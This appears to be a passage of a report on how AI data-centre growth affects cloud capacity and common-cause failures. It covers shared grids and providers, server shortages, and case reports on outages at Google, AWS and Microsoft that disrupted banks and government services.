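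The best figures on a cluster of data centres come from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves much of Virginia. Dominion's preliminary slides, published with Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, describe two "load pockets" in northern Virginia, where many data centres draw on the same part of the network. The maximum load is 4,247.6 megawatts in the Loudoun County pocket and 2,186.2 megawatts in the Prince William pocket. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

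The two pockets peak at different times, so their combined draw stays below the sum of their peaks, about 6,434 megawatts. Two smaller pockets elsewhere in the state reach 519 and 383.8 megawatts. Dominion puts all data centres at 27% of its previous record peak. The whole zone, including homes, offices and factories, set a new summer record of 25,192 megawatts in July 2026.

Nobody publishes how much of the load in the two northern pockets comes from AI. Utilities meter the total electricity entering a site, which doesn't show whether the servers are training a model or storing medical records. A colocation company may not know what its tenants run.

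If the seven sites Epoch AI lists in Virginia were all of average size, they would need about 1.4 gigawatts including cooling, a little over a fifth of the two pockets' combined maximum. The true share could be far from this, since some of the seven may lie outside the pockets and the list omits many smaller and older sites. Dominion also says the two pockets carry 70% of the world's internet traffic. That figure is difficult to check, but if it is anywhere near right, the pockets contain a great deal of ordinary computing.

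NERC has drafted a definition of a "computational load site" that puts ordinary software, AI and cryptocurrency mining in a single category. New rules would require operators of large sites to register, but planners could not tell from the definition alone which sites run AI.

Dominion's figures are good evidence that AI and other computing can lose grid power together, because the Virginia sites in Epoch AI's records and the rest of the state's data centres use the same transmission system. But they can't show that AI makes a failure there more likely, since a drop in Loudoun's demand might come from any kind of data centre.

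AI sites and critical services on the same grid can also fare differently in a blackout. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup generation than their peak demand. In a long blackout, such a site would have to shut down most of its chips, while a bank's data centre with full diesel tanks kept running.

### Banks, hospitals and governments on the same clouds

The fewer cloud providers there are, the more likely two unrelated organisations are to depend on the same one. Retail Banker International, a trade publication, puts AWS at up to 30% of the world cloud market, Microsoft's Azure at about 20% and Google Cloud at 13%. If two organisations each chose one provider at random, weighted by market share, there would be about a 15% chance that both chose the same one of these three.

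Large AI developers use several cloud providers, which makes them much more likely to share one with critical services. OpenAI is Microsoft's largest customer for ordinary, non-GPU computing, according to people interviewed for a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI has also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon, and it uses Oracle's campus at Abilene. Any bank that rents from Amazon or Microsoft, which together have about half the cloud market, therefore shares a provider with OpenAI, though not necessarily a region or a building.

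Market share is a weak guide to critical dependence because it measures revenue, so a film studio's bill counts as much as a payment system's of the same size. Outages are better evidence of who depends on whom. On 20 October 2025, a failure at AWS disrupted apps from Lloyds Bank and its subsidiaries Halifax and Bank of Scotland. It also affected Barclays, the British tax authority HMRC and, intermittently for much of the day, customers of the Australian bank ANZ. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer quoted by Retail Banker International, traced the fault to US-East-1, Amazon's region in northern Virginia, and listed AI-driven platforms among the services affected.

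This is direct evidence that one provider's failure can affect banks, a government department and AI services on the same day. It does not show how heavily each of them depends on that provider. A bank whose phone app stops working may still be able to process card payments, and a list of affected names doesn't show which services failed. The list would also omit organisations that run in AWS but had a working failover.

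There is less evidence about hospitals. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounded flights and halted hospital operations. Hospitals and airlines clearly shared that software, but the outage is not evidence of whether hospital records are stored in the same cloud regions as AI. EU law requires banks and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers, which should eventually be better evidence for banks than lists of outage victims.

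### Shortages of ordinary machines

Sharing a provider also matters after a failure, when customers who kept no spare servers have to request new ones. Since 2025, many customers have had trouble getting new servers even when nothing had failed.

Microsoft's shortage is among the best documented. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with Microsoft's internal forecasts, that new Azure subscriptions would be restricted through the first half of 2026 in important hubs, including northern Virginia and Texas. The shortage affected both GPU servers and servers that use central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run databases and websites. Microsoft could make exceptions for key customers, and many of its European regions still accepted unrestricted new subscriptions. A spokesperson said most US regions and services had room for existing customers to keep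 growing.

Existing customers did run into limits in some places. In August 2025 the database company MongoDB, whose cloud service runs partly on Azure, reported capacity constraints in several regions, including two in the eastern United States and one in Germany. According to MongoDB's *Capacity Constrained Azure regions eastus, eastus2, germanywestcentral and more* (2025), its engineers found a workaround for larger databases but warned customers on two smaller sizes that they might still hit limits, and advised them to upgrade.

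In 2026 the problem was acute in Microsoft's UK South region. One customer told Computer Weekly that it had moved 75% of its staff to virtual desktops when Microsoft denied all its requests for more Intel or AMD machines. The company was using only about 40 virtual processors. It could not simply move the desktops to a region abroad, because many of its clients required it to keep their data in the UK.

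*Azure UK South Capacity Constraints*, which the Microsoft reseller Cisilion wrote after discussions with Microsoft, explains that existing systems kept running and that the shortage was not an outage. Customers who wanted more machines had to apply through Microsoft's support staff, who considered how much each customer needed the machines to be in Britain. Access to capacity spread across availability zones was limited for new work, and only customers who already ran such systems might be allowed to extend them. Microsoft suggested Sweden to customers who needed zones. It also suggested UK West, its other British region, which has no zones.

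These restrictions can stop customers from preparing for a failure. A customer whose system runs in one zone might be unable to get the machines to copy it to two more. A customer that plans to request servers during an emergency is worse off, because a review by support staff could take longer than the outage. Many UK South customers use UK West, a single data centre, as their standby site. If UK South failed, those who had not reserved machines in UK West would all request them at once. Microsoft's *Azure Capacity Resource Gallery* advises partners to encourage customers to use several regions and plan their capacity early, which helps only customers who do so before a crisis.

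However, a provider that refuses new customers in a region might still have machines there, held in reserve for existing customers. Microsoft told Bloomberg that it uses "capacity preservation methods" when demand jumps unexpectedly. Outsiders can't tell such a reserve from a real shortage. The refusal of a small request from an existing customer in UK South fits a real shortage better, but it is one customer's account.

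In October 2026, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said AWS had sold all of its 2026 capacity, most of its 2027 capacity and a good part of its 2028 capacity, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. He was talking about large blocks of capacity that customers commit to in advance, and he added that AWS always leaves some for on-demand use. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* also notes that the pre-sold capacity excludes EC2, the service through which AWS rents out ordinary servers. Jassy's remark therefore doesn't show that a bank would be unable to rent a server.

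Other reports suggest that ordinary servers are scarce at AWS too. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that practitioners discussing Jassy's comments described trouble getting on-demand EC2 machines, and similar limits at other providers. In May 2026 AWS executives told engineers to save computing capacity wherever they could, including on CPU servers, according to 董's *Agentic AI新趋势*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. The summary also describes an engineer who waited days for servers that used to take hours.

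According to the same account, however, a consultant who helps companies use AWS had seen no operational shortage of CPU capacity that customers had secured by contract. AWS maintained that it could meet the computing needs of the vast majority of its customers. Customers who had no contract and expected to find a machine when they needed one would be most exposed to a shortage, including those who relied on this instead of buying spare servers.

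### How much of the shortage comes from AI

*AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes all three large providers as short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. AI contributes to the shortage in several ways, some of which reduce the supply of machines that critical services use.

The most direct overlap is that AI companies rent ordinary processors. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, run code, search files and call other software, mostly on CPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta signed a multibillion-dollar contract for tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's own CPU, to run such work. AWS says that 98% of its thousand largest EC2 customers also use Graviton. Two large customers, which Amazon does not name, asked to buy all the Graviton capacity available in 2026. Amazon refused because other customers needed it.

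Training also uses CPUs. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* reports that on Amazon's July 2026 earnings call, Jassy attributed growth in the ordinary cloud business partly to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Intel executives said in April that running AI models took one CPU for every four GPUs, and in July that the ratio was approaching one to one. Intel benefits from that message because it sells CPUs, although executives at AMD and Arm made similar comments.

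AI also affects which chips factories make. The chipmaker TSMC prioritizes AI chips on its most advanced production lines, which leaves less room for CPUs, according to Quartz. Memory is also scarce, and buyers rushed to order CPUs before prices rose further. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon raised its planned investment for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion because of memory costs, and still did not expect to meet all demand in 2026 or 2027.

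But cloud shortages are older than the present AI boom. Around the outbreak of the war in Ukraine, DCD reported that Microsoft's two British regions had stopped accepting new customers for virtual machines and a database service. Demand for AI also pays for new construction. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027, and it would probably have built less without AI customers. Some of the scarcity also comes from waste. *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (Stevens, 2026) reports an interview at an AWS conference in which a ScaleOps executive said that capacity customers have already paid for is sitting idle. ScaleOps sells software for managing cloud resources, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. During a failover, an idle server can help only the customer who holds it.

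In UK South, several customers blamed Microsoft's push to sell its Copilot AI products, and Sayers argued that a few hundred GPUs can use up a data centre's power and cooling. Microsoft replied that demand for Azure in Britain was strong, and did not mention AI. Neither side published how many machines were used for AI.

Strong evidence shows that AI takes up ordinary processors. Whether this has left less room for failover depends on how full each zone is, because a region with three equal zones can absorb the loss of one only if they are at most two-thirds full. Providers do not publish those figures. Longer waits and refused requests are indirect signs, but they make it likely that customers without reserved machines have less to fall back on than they did a few years ago. The London outage in which some customers' failovers failed is closer to a direct test.

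### Stopping AI jobs to free machines

Providers respond to the worry about spare capacity by saying that much AI work can wait. They can stop a training job, a bulk summarising task or an experiment and give its machines to a hospital. AWS already rents out spare servers, called "spot" instances, at a steep discount and can take them back with two minutes' notice.

When a zone fails, a provider can cover the whole shortage by stopping interruptible jobs, if there are enough of them and they run on machines the displaced customers can use. A region that looks dangerously full may therefore be safe.

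Much of the largest-scale AI work doesn't share servers with critical services. Frontier training runs on GPUs, Trainium chips and similar processors, which a payment database can't use. The servers that hold these chips also contain CPUs, but the provider would have to set them up to accept ordinary customers' systems. Many of the chips are also far from where critical services need capacity. Stopping a training job in Abilene, Texas, would not free up a server in the London region, where a British bank may be required to keep its data.

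AI work that runs on CPUs is a better match, because preparing training data, testing code that a model has written and running agents all use the same kinds of machines as ordinary software. But Meta has a multi-year contract for its Graviton cores, and a customer who has paid for guaranteed capacity has no obvious reason to give it up in someone else's emergency. AWS can reclaim only its spot machines at will, and these have become harder to get in large numbers in recent months, according to 董. AWS may be selling more of its servers on firm terms, which would leave it less to reclaim in an emergency, or spot customers may be competing harder for the same pool.

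Providers can also free capacity by cutting back their own work. Microsoft told some employees to close internal projects in regions short of capacity, and AWS set its teams deadlines for reducing their server use. One UK South customer had heard that Microsoft was moving its Microsoft 365 services out of the region's data centres to make room. These measures free suitable machines where they are needed, but each took weeks or months to plan, and a provider that has already closed its idle projects cannot do so again when a zone fails.

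## Case reports: cloud outages from lost power, failed cooling and attack

A power failure in Google's London region on 20 October 2026 forced customers in one availability zone to look for capacity elsewhere within minutes. Google's report explains the cause and describes which services moved to the surviving zones and which got stuck.

Overheating in the Netherlands and Virginia, a fire in South Korea and drone strikes in the Gulf have also shut data centres since September 2025. It is unclear whether AI helped cause any of these shutdowns or slowed the recovery.

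### London: why the generators never started

The London building has two utility feeders, a standby connection, batteries and diesel generators. On 14 October a routine generator test revealed problems, and staff opened the circuit breaker on feeder B to make repairs. Feeder A then supplied the whole site. At 06:53 on 20 October an underground cable failed on the utility's network, outside Google's property, and feeder A lost power.

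A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, should then have started the generators. Its sensors measured voltage on the utility's side of the breakers, where feeder B still had voltage even though the open breaker kept electricity from reaching the building. The controller treated that voltage as a healthy supply and sent no start signal.

The site had a backup controller, but it ran the same program and read the same sensors as the first, so it failed in the same way. In the beta-factor model, β is 1 for this kind of fault, so the backup adds no protection against it. Staff tried to move the load remotely through the controllers, but the same voltage reading blocked them. They then switched the site to its standby connection by hand, but the batteries had already run out, about seven minutes after the cable failed.

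The repair on feeder B removed the spare feeder and left an open breaker with live voltage behind it, the condition that exposed the controllers' error. If both feeders had lost voltage at the source, the generators would have received their signal to start. Because the generators could not start automatically during the repair, multiplying the chance of a cable fault in that period by the usual chance of a generator failing to start would have badly underestimated the risk.

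Google Cloud has since changed the program to check the position of the breakers as well as the voltage. It also set out to check sites worldwide that have a similar layout and controllers from the same manufacturers, since the same design error could be present in many buildings. Staff in London now practise restoring power by hand before the batteries run out, twice per shift.

AI had no reported role in this outage. AI load could in principle have contributed to the original fault, since heavy demand can wear out a cable, but Google reports only that the fault was on the utility's network. The later steps, a repair and a badly written control program, could have occurred in a data centre with no AI chips.

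### Eighty minutes without power, six hours without service

| Time (BST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:53 | The cable fails and the batteries take over |
| 07:00 | The batteries run out and the zone loses power |
| 07:09 | Work starts to move automatically to the other two zones |
| 07:54 | The standby connection supplies the site |
| 08:20 | The data halls have power again |
| 08:50 | Storage devices begin to recover from the sudden shutdown |
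| 11:45 | Engineers start to return traffic to the zone, a little at a time |
| 13:08 | 99.5% of virtual machines are healthy |

The data halls were without power for 80 minutes, but service took another four hours and 48 minutes to return. Most of that time was spent recovering storage devices, which have to check their data after a sudden power loss before anyone can safely use them. The zone had a very large number of these devices. Google's engineers held back services that would have made the recovery harder, accepting a longer outage to avoid losing customers' data.

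Customers whose systems were entirely in the failed zone had to wait for disk checks, and spare machines in the zone would not have shortened the wait. AI could therefore have made recovery harder only for customers who tried to leave the zone.

### Which services moved

Google's routing software and customers' own systems began sending work to the surviving zones at 07:09. The surge used up their processing capacity. Queues formed, database failovers slowed, and requests failed intermittently across the region. Some of Google's regional control planes also kept calling unresponsive components in the failed zone and waiting for replies until engineers changed the routing.

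Services that had promised to survive the loss of a zone did so to very different degrees:

| Service | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bigtable, with copies in several zones | Large database | Failed over as designed |
| Dataflow | Data processing | Sent new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute, apart from a few that a fault sent to the failed zone |
| Cloud SQL, high-availability version | Ordinary databases | Many failed over at once; most of the rest recovered by 09:00, and the last by 19:00 |
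| AlloyDB, regional version | Databases | Failovers started up to 95 minutes late |
| Apigee X | Handles requests between companies' software | Returned errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes |

Apigee X keeps three copies of its data and needs two of them to agree before it answers a request. With one copy in each of three zones, it can keep running after losing any one zone. A scheduling error had put two of the copies in the zone that lost power, so the remaining copy could not answer requests alone. With that layout, losing one particular zone of the three stops the service, so these customers had no more protection against the loss of a zone than a single copy would have given them. Google says the errors came from a small number of clusters, and it now plans to force every instance to spread its copies over all three zones.

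Bigtable customers who had paid for copies in several zones already had a working database in another zone when the power failed. It had enough capacity for the extra load, so they didn't need to request new machines from the control plane. Customers whose only copy was in the failed zone lost service until the zone returned, as Google tells them to expect.

Cloud SQL and AlloyDB had standby copies too, but some relied on a type of disk that Google replicates across zones. Parts of the London zone failed in an unusual order, and the software that detects a lost zone did not handle it well. About 4% of the regional AlloyDB databases got stuck during failover, and staff had to recover them by hand.

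The delays also spread from service to service. Looker, a tool for business reports, depends on Cloud SQL and on Google's Kubernetes service, which runs customers' applications across groups of machines. At first, about 45% of Looker installations stopped responding. Staff restarted part of the system and cut this to about 15% within two hours, but trouble in the Kubernetes control plane then raised it to about 35%. This resembles the recovery coupling Danziger and Barabási describe, in which a system can't fully recover while a system it depends on is still broken.

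### Did the region run out of machines?

Google acknowledges that some customers could not restart their virtual machines in another zone, partly because of "capacity constraints" and partly because of difficulty replicating their storage, but it does not say how many failures each caused. Kubernetes customers could also add machines in the surviving zones only up to the capacity available. Engineers gave priority to customers with active reservations. At 12:58, almost six hours into the outage, Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) still warned customers that they might not be able to create new workloads.

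The spare-capacity formula predicts refused requests when a region with three equal zones is more than two-thirds full. But more servers would not have fixed two faults in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. A critical job needed to grow during the failover and couldn't, because it depended on an automatic scaling system. BigQuery also limited requests too broadly, so about 1% of requests failed for some customers who had nothing in the failed zone. A sudden surge can also be larger than the work it replaces, because software often repeats requests that time out.

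The London outage shows that a failed zone can leave neighbouring zones short of capacity, but not how full those zones were or how many of their ordinary processors were running AI work. Google doesn't break down the machines in use by type of customer, and it doesn't mention stopping any AI jobs to free space. Customers with reservations got machines first, which would have protected a bank that had reserved capacity, whether it was competing with AI companies or online shops.

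The outage also affected Google's own AI products. In a version of its report dated 27 October, Google listed Vertex AI Prediction, which runs customers' finished AI models, among the products that degraded unexpectedly because capacity ran out and control-plane requests timed out. It also listed Speech-to-Text, which transcribes recordings, and Dialogflow CX, which companies use to build chatbots, as affected. This is good evidence that one failure can disrupt AI inference and critical services together, in this case a power failure that neither had caused.

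### Banks, courts and hospitals

Revolut, a digital bank, suffered most among the firms that described their problems publicly. *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Revolut confirmed trouble with card payments, transfers, cash withdrawals, its trading platform and sign-ins. Lloyds told customers that its app was online and they could log in, although some had problems with certain services. *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, also lists Halifax and HSBC among the banks that reported disruption.

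Google found no impact outside its London region, but apps in other countries can depend on servers in London. Inside IT's *Grossausfall bei Google Cloud* (2026) reports that in Switzerland the outage mainly affected bank customers. The effects also lasted longer than Google's own outage. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026), a commentary by a technology adviser, reports that Revolut's app and cards were still partly degraded at 5 pm, four hours after almost all of Google's virtual machines were healthy.

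The evidence that the Google outage disrupted courts is weaker. Cloud Video Platform, which courts in England and Wales use for some remote hearings, had problems that day. Tom's Guide's *Google Cloud is down in the UK* attributed interrupted court video streams to the outage, but the courts service's notice mentioned only its "technology partners", and Ingham found the link to Google unclear.

There is hardly any evidence about hospitals. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, a Reuters story, lists NHS England among the services for which Downdetector showed reports of problems. Downdetector gathers complaints from users and other sources, so its figures can show that people had trouble with a website and blamed the NHS, but not that a hospital lost its records or delayed an operation. NHS England did not immediately respond to Reuters.

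The same story shows how easily a list of victims can become too long. Royal Mail appeared on Downdetector too, but told Reuters that letter and parcel deliveries were unaffected. ING Germany had trouble with its website and app that day and found no sign that an outside supplier was responsible, but a count of names from Downdetector would have treated its failure as part of Google's.

News reports named the affected firms but did not count failed payments, so they measure the harm poorly. A customer whose card fails may have another card or cash, but when many cards fail at once, shops are harmed too. Ingham reports that in June 2026 Worldpay, a large payment processor, had intermittent trouble authorising transactions after a power disruption at a third party, and that some pubs and shops took only cash during an England World Cup match.

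### Monzo's second bank

Neely contrasts Revolut with Monzo, another British digital bank, which he says built a separate backup bank "for exactly this scenario". The backup, Monzo Stand-in, is a real safeguard, but in February 2025 Monzo explained that its main platform runs on Amazon's cloud and Stand-in runs on Google's. Unless Monzo has changed this since, the London outage struck the provider of its backup and did not affect its main bank, so customers would have noticed nothing even without Stand-in. If Stand-in runs in Google's London region, Monzo may have spent that morning without a backup.

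Stand-in is still one of the most carefully separated backups that any bank has described. The main platform has about 3,000 small software services, while Stand-in has 18, which cover only card payments, cash withdrawals, bank transfers, balances, and freezing a lost card. Monzo wrote the two platforms' services separately, so each platform has its own code for approving payments and its own connections to the payment networks. The app regularly checks whether Stand-in is active and, if so, switches to a simpler screen.

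Monzo copies data to Stand-in without making the main platform wait, so Stand-in's records may be slightly out of date. Monzo accepted this to keep the platforms separate. If a bank records a payment only after both platforms have stored it, their records stay identical, but the failure of either platform stops the whole bank.

Monzo wrote different software because, it argues, extra data centres don't help if they all run the same faulty program. The two controllers in London failed in just this way. In the beta-factor model, Monzo wrote different software to lower β. A bank that copies the same system to three zones lowers only the risk from power, cooling and other local faults.

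*UK's Digital Bank Monzo Rolls Out Backup Banking Platform Following Outage* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Monzo switched on Stand-in, its backup platform, on 19 August 2026 after technical problems disrupted its app and payments. Customers had trouble with transfers, and some had trouble with card payments. A backup like this shortens an outage and keeps the most important services running, but customers can still notice the failure.

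### Overheating

Early on 16 July 2026, local time, a three-millisecond voltage drop reached a Dutch data centre that hosts part of Google's europe-west4 region. Google Cloud (2026) describes two chains of failure that started there.

Breakers on both utility feeds opened, and the site's diesel-driven backup units were meant to take over. The unit on side B worked, but the one on side A failed because of faulty electrical components. Three rows of servers that depended on side A then switched automatically to side B. Two switched successfully, but the third drew too much load, tripped a breaker and lost all power. Google traced this to a discrepancy in how much load it had deployed there, which it was still investigating. For that row, the second power path existed but didn't have enough spare capacity for the load that moved to it.

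The voltage drop knocked out a chiller controller, which then failed to send a restart signal to the pumps that circulate chilled water. The chillers had electricity the whole time but shut down because the water had stopped circulating. Construction had made a backup cooling source unavailable. Staff eventually restarted the pumps by switching them to manual control.

The effects arrived in this order:

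- After 68 minutes, all six of the affected storage clusters had shut themselves down because of the heat.
- After about two hours, the data hall reached 44°C, above the safe limit for the machines.
- After three and a half hours, staff had finished shutting down the equipment that they could still reach.
- After four hours and 41 minutes, cooling had fully recovered.

In the engineering model that ACHR News describes, full cooling returns eight and a half minutes after a power failure. Cooling in the Dutch hall took more than 30 times as long to return because the pumps did not restart as the model assumes. Service took almost 15 hours to return completely.

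The outage affected only a few dozen customers, and Google's account covers VMware systems, dedicated servers and storage, not AI chips. But if an AI hall of the same size gave off ten times the heat and lost cooling completely, it would warm up about ten times as fast, leaving staff roughly 12 minutes instead of the two hours that Google's staff had. This estimate is crude because liquid-cooled AI racks behave differently, but it suggests that a broken pump controller would cause more trouble in an AI hall than in an ordinary one.

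Cooling failures of this kind predate the AI boom. On 19 July 2022, several redundant cooling systems failed at once in a building that hosts another zone of Google's London region, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022). Google closed the incident almost 39 hours after it began. That day was Britain's hottest on record, with temperatures above 40°C, and Oracle's London region also had cooling trouble, according to DCD's *Cooling failure brings down Google Cloud data center in London*. Hot weather affects every cooling system in a city at once, regardless of who owns it or what its servers are doing.

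A cooling failure in one of Amazon's northern Virginia zones on 7 and 8 May 2026 disrupted Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, which published its own post-mortem. Northern Virginia has many data centres, including AI sites, but location alone does not show that AI hardware caused the overheating. Investigators would need to know whether the failed equipment cooled AI racks, whether AI load had pushed the cooling plant close to its limit before the fault, and whether the temperature rose faster than it would in an ordinary hall. Overheating does not show what the servers were computing either, since the Dutch and London buildings overheated because of a pump controller and a heatwave.

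Coinbase's disruption shows that it depended on one zone. If a single zone's failure interrupts a service, either the service kept something essential in that zone or its failover did not fully work. An exchange can have these problems whether or not it shares a building with AI.

### A fire with no second copy

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion backup battery caught fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries out of a server room. The fire destroyed 96 government systems, and officials shut down 551 more to protect them, so 647 were initially out of service. The affected services included the postal service's banking system, mobile identity cards and the main website for government services.

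The central government had put many unrelated services in one building, and too few of them had a live copy elsewhere. The largest permanent loss was about 858 terabytes of files from G-Drive, an online file store for civil servants that had no outside backup. If the services and files had been copied to another city, the fire would have caused a shorter outage and the files would have survived.

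AI played no known part in starting the fire, but the case is the clearest example of how severe a common-cause failure can be. London's systems came back within hours because their disks survived, while Daejeon's took weeks and some data was never recovered. A failure spreads more widely when more services share a building, but how long it lasts depends largely on whether a second copy exists.

### Drones over the Gulf

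On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike nearby damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. The strikes impaired two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirati region at the same time, and the affected customers included banks and payment companies.

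Cloud providers plan for the loss of one zone. In a region with three equal zones, the other two can take over all the work if each zone was at most two-thirds full. If two zones fail, the last one can carry everything only if each was at most a third full, and few customers pay for that much idle capacity. Customers with a copy in another region could move to it, but a bank may not be allowed to keep a copy outside the country.

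The distance between zones makes accidents independent, but an attacker who wants to stop a whole region will deliberately target several zones. The probability of losing two zones then depends on the attacker's weapons and intentions, and decades of outage records contain almost nothing to help estimate it.

The main evidence that AI may have made these sites targets is a statement by Iran's Fars news agency, which linked the Bahrain strike to the data centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military buys cloud computing and AI models from large American technology companies. If AI makes a data centre more useful in war, it also gives an enemy more reason to attack it, and an attack would also harm banks in the same region.

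There are good reasons to doubt that AI was decisive. Fars's explanation concerned military support in general, which cloud companies provided long before the current AI boom. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirati region in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and sold ordinary computing in both. Iranian attacks in the same period also struck airports and other civilian sites unrelated to computing. A public justification issued after an attack is weak evidence of why the attackers chose the target.

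Better evidence would be a pattern in the choice of targets, such as repeated strikes on AI campuses that spared ordinary cloud buildings nearby. The Gulf strikes show only that a cloud region can become a military target because of what some of its customers do. That is still serious for banks, which then share the risk with all of the region's other customers.

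## Case reports: cloud outages from software faults

A software fault can stop a service in every building at once while the power and cooling work normally, as happened in Amazon's outage of October 2025 and Microsoft's of November 2026. Much of the risk would therefore remain even if the cables, batteries and chillers never failed.

### How Amazon deleted its own database's address

DynamoDB is a database service that many Amazon customers use and many of Amazon's own services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numerical addresses of working load balancers. Load balancers spread incoming requests over many servers. The list of addresses changes constantly, so Amazon updates it automatically.

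AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two parts of the updating software. A "Planner" regularly writes a new plan for which load balancers each address should point to. An "Enactor" puts the plan into effect, and for safety Amazon runs three Enactors, one in each of three availability zones. In the northern Virginia region, late on 19 October, they interfered with each other:

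1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. A second Enactor quickly applied a much newer plan to every address and started deleting old plans.
3. The slow Enactor, which did not repeat its check, wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main regional address.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the live one. This removed every numerical address from the record and left the system unable to apply another plan.

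Programs that looked up DynamoDB now got an empty answer. Staff found the source of the trouble in 50 minutes and had to repair the record by hand. AWS divides what followed into three periods, given here in Pacific time, which is eight hours behind Britain:

| Period | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | Connections to DynamoDB | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| 2:25 am to 10:36 am | Launches of new servers (some new servers had connection trouble until 1:50 pm) | 8 hours 11 minutes |
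| 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Connections through some load balancers | 8 hours 39 minutes |

Launches on EC2, the service that rents out servers, had begun to fail as soon as DynamoDB did. EC2 can place new work on a physical machine only if its management software holds a current "lease" on that machine. The software relies on DynamoDB to renew leases every few minutes, so leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable.

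When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many machines that leases expired again before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers began to limit new requests and restart the management software, and by 5:28 am every machine had a lease.

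New servers could then start, but a backlog in another system meant that many had no working network connection at first. These servers failed the load balancers' health checks and then passed later ones, so the load balancers kept removing and restoring capacity. The extra work overloaded the health checks and triggered automatic failover between zones. Failover is meant to protect against a broken zone, but it took more capacity out of service by removing healthy servers from working zones. Engineers ended the connection errors at 9:36 am by switching off the automatic failover.

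The address was correct again after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage lasted another 12 hours. As in London, the systems that depended on the failed part took much longer to recover than the part itself.

### Why three zones gave no protection

All three zones had power and working machines, but they shared one regional address for DynamoDB and one regional plan, which AWS had chosen because it made capacity easier to manage. A customer with servers in all three zones therefore lost access to the database from all of them.

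The Enactors ran on separate machines in separate zones, but they used the same software to write to the same record. In the beta-factor model, this fault has a β of 1, like the one in London's two controllers. In the Amazon case, however, the duplication was part of the cause, because a single Enactor could not have overwritten its own newer plan in this way.

Customers who used DynamoDB's "global tables", which keep copies of data in several regions, could still read and write their data in other regions, although changes took longer to copy to and from Virginia. Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, which supports AWS's advice to run spare servers in advance instead of requesting them in an emergency.

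The outage also caused some problems in other regions. Some customers got errors when they tried to sign in to manage systems outside Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world if they used one common type of login, because Redshift looked up their permissions in Virginia.

The failed launches also show that counting refused requests can misleadingly suggest that AI has used up the spare machines. Customers asking for new servers received an "insufficient capacity" error, the same message they might get in a region that was full. The machines existed, but a control plane problem kept EC2 from assigning them.

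AI could still slow this kind of recovery. If the leases expired because there were too many machines to process in time, a region that grows to serve AI customers would be harder to restart. AWS does not report how many machines were running AI work, so this is only a possible mechanism.

### Banks, the tax office and AI on the same morning

In Britain, the outage began just before 8 am on a Monday and hit the tax authority HMRC and several banks, including Lloyds and Barclays. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* also lists the brokerage Robinhood and the messaging services Signal and Slack, and reports that taxpayers could not reach HMRC's website. The chief executive of Perplexity, an AI search company, said that day that Amazon's outage had taken its service down.

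Amazon has had a British region since 2016, so it is not obvious why a fault in Virginia affected HMRC. Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office* quotes Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who thought that at least part of the HMRC and Lloyds systems must depend on Virginia. HMRC and Lloyds might have chosen this, or it might have come with software they bought from another company that uses Amazon, in which case a bank might not know of the dependence until the Virginia region fails.

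The outage hit AI and critical services together even though they didn't share a building, but it is not evidence that AI makes failures more likely. AWS attributes the outage to a dormant timing error, and its explanation doesn't depend on how much AI work the region was doing. But Gergely points out that AWS never explained why the first Enactor was so slow, so the trigger is still unknown.

Microsoft had a similar failure nine days after Amazon's. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that a faulty configuration spread through Azure Front Door, the network that routes web traffic to many of Microsoft's and its customers' services. Even partly healthy regions were available only intermittently. Microsoft blocked further changes and returned its global network to the last configuration known to work.

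### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most affected users of Exchange Online, which stores email and calendars for companies and governments, lost access to their mailboxes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the outage affected 74 countries. Microsoft measured the outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes, but the Microsoft 365 specialist Tony Redmond got his email back after nearly 18 hours (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

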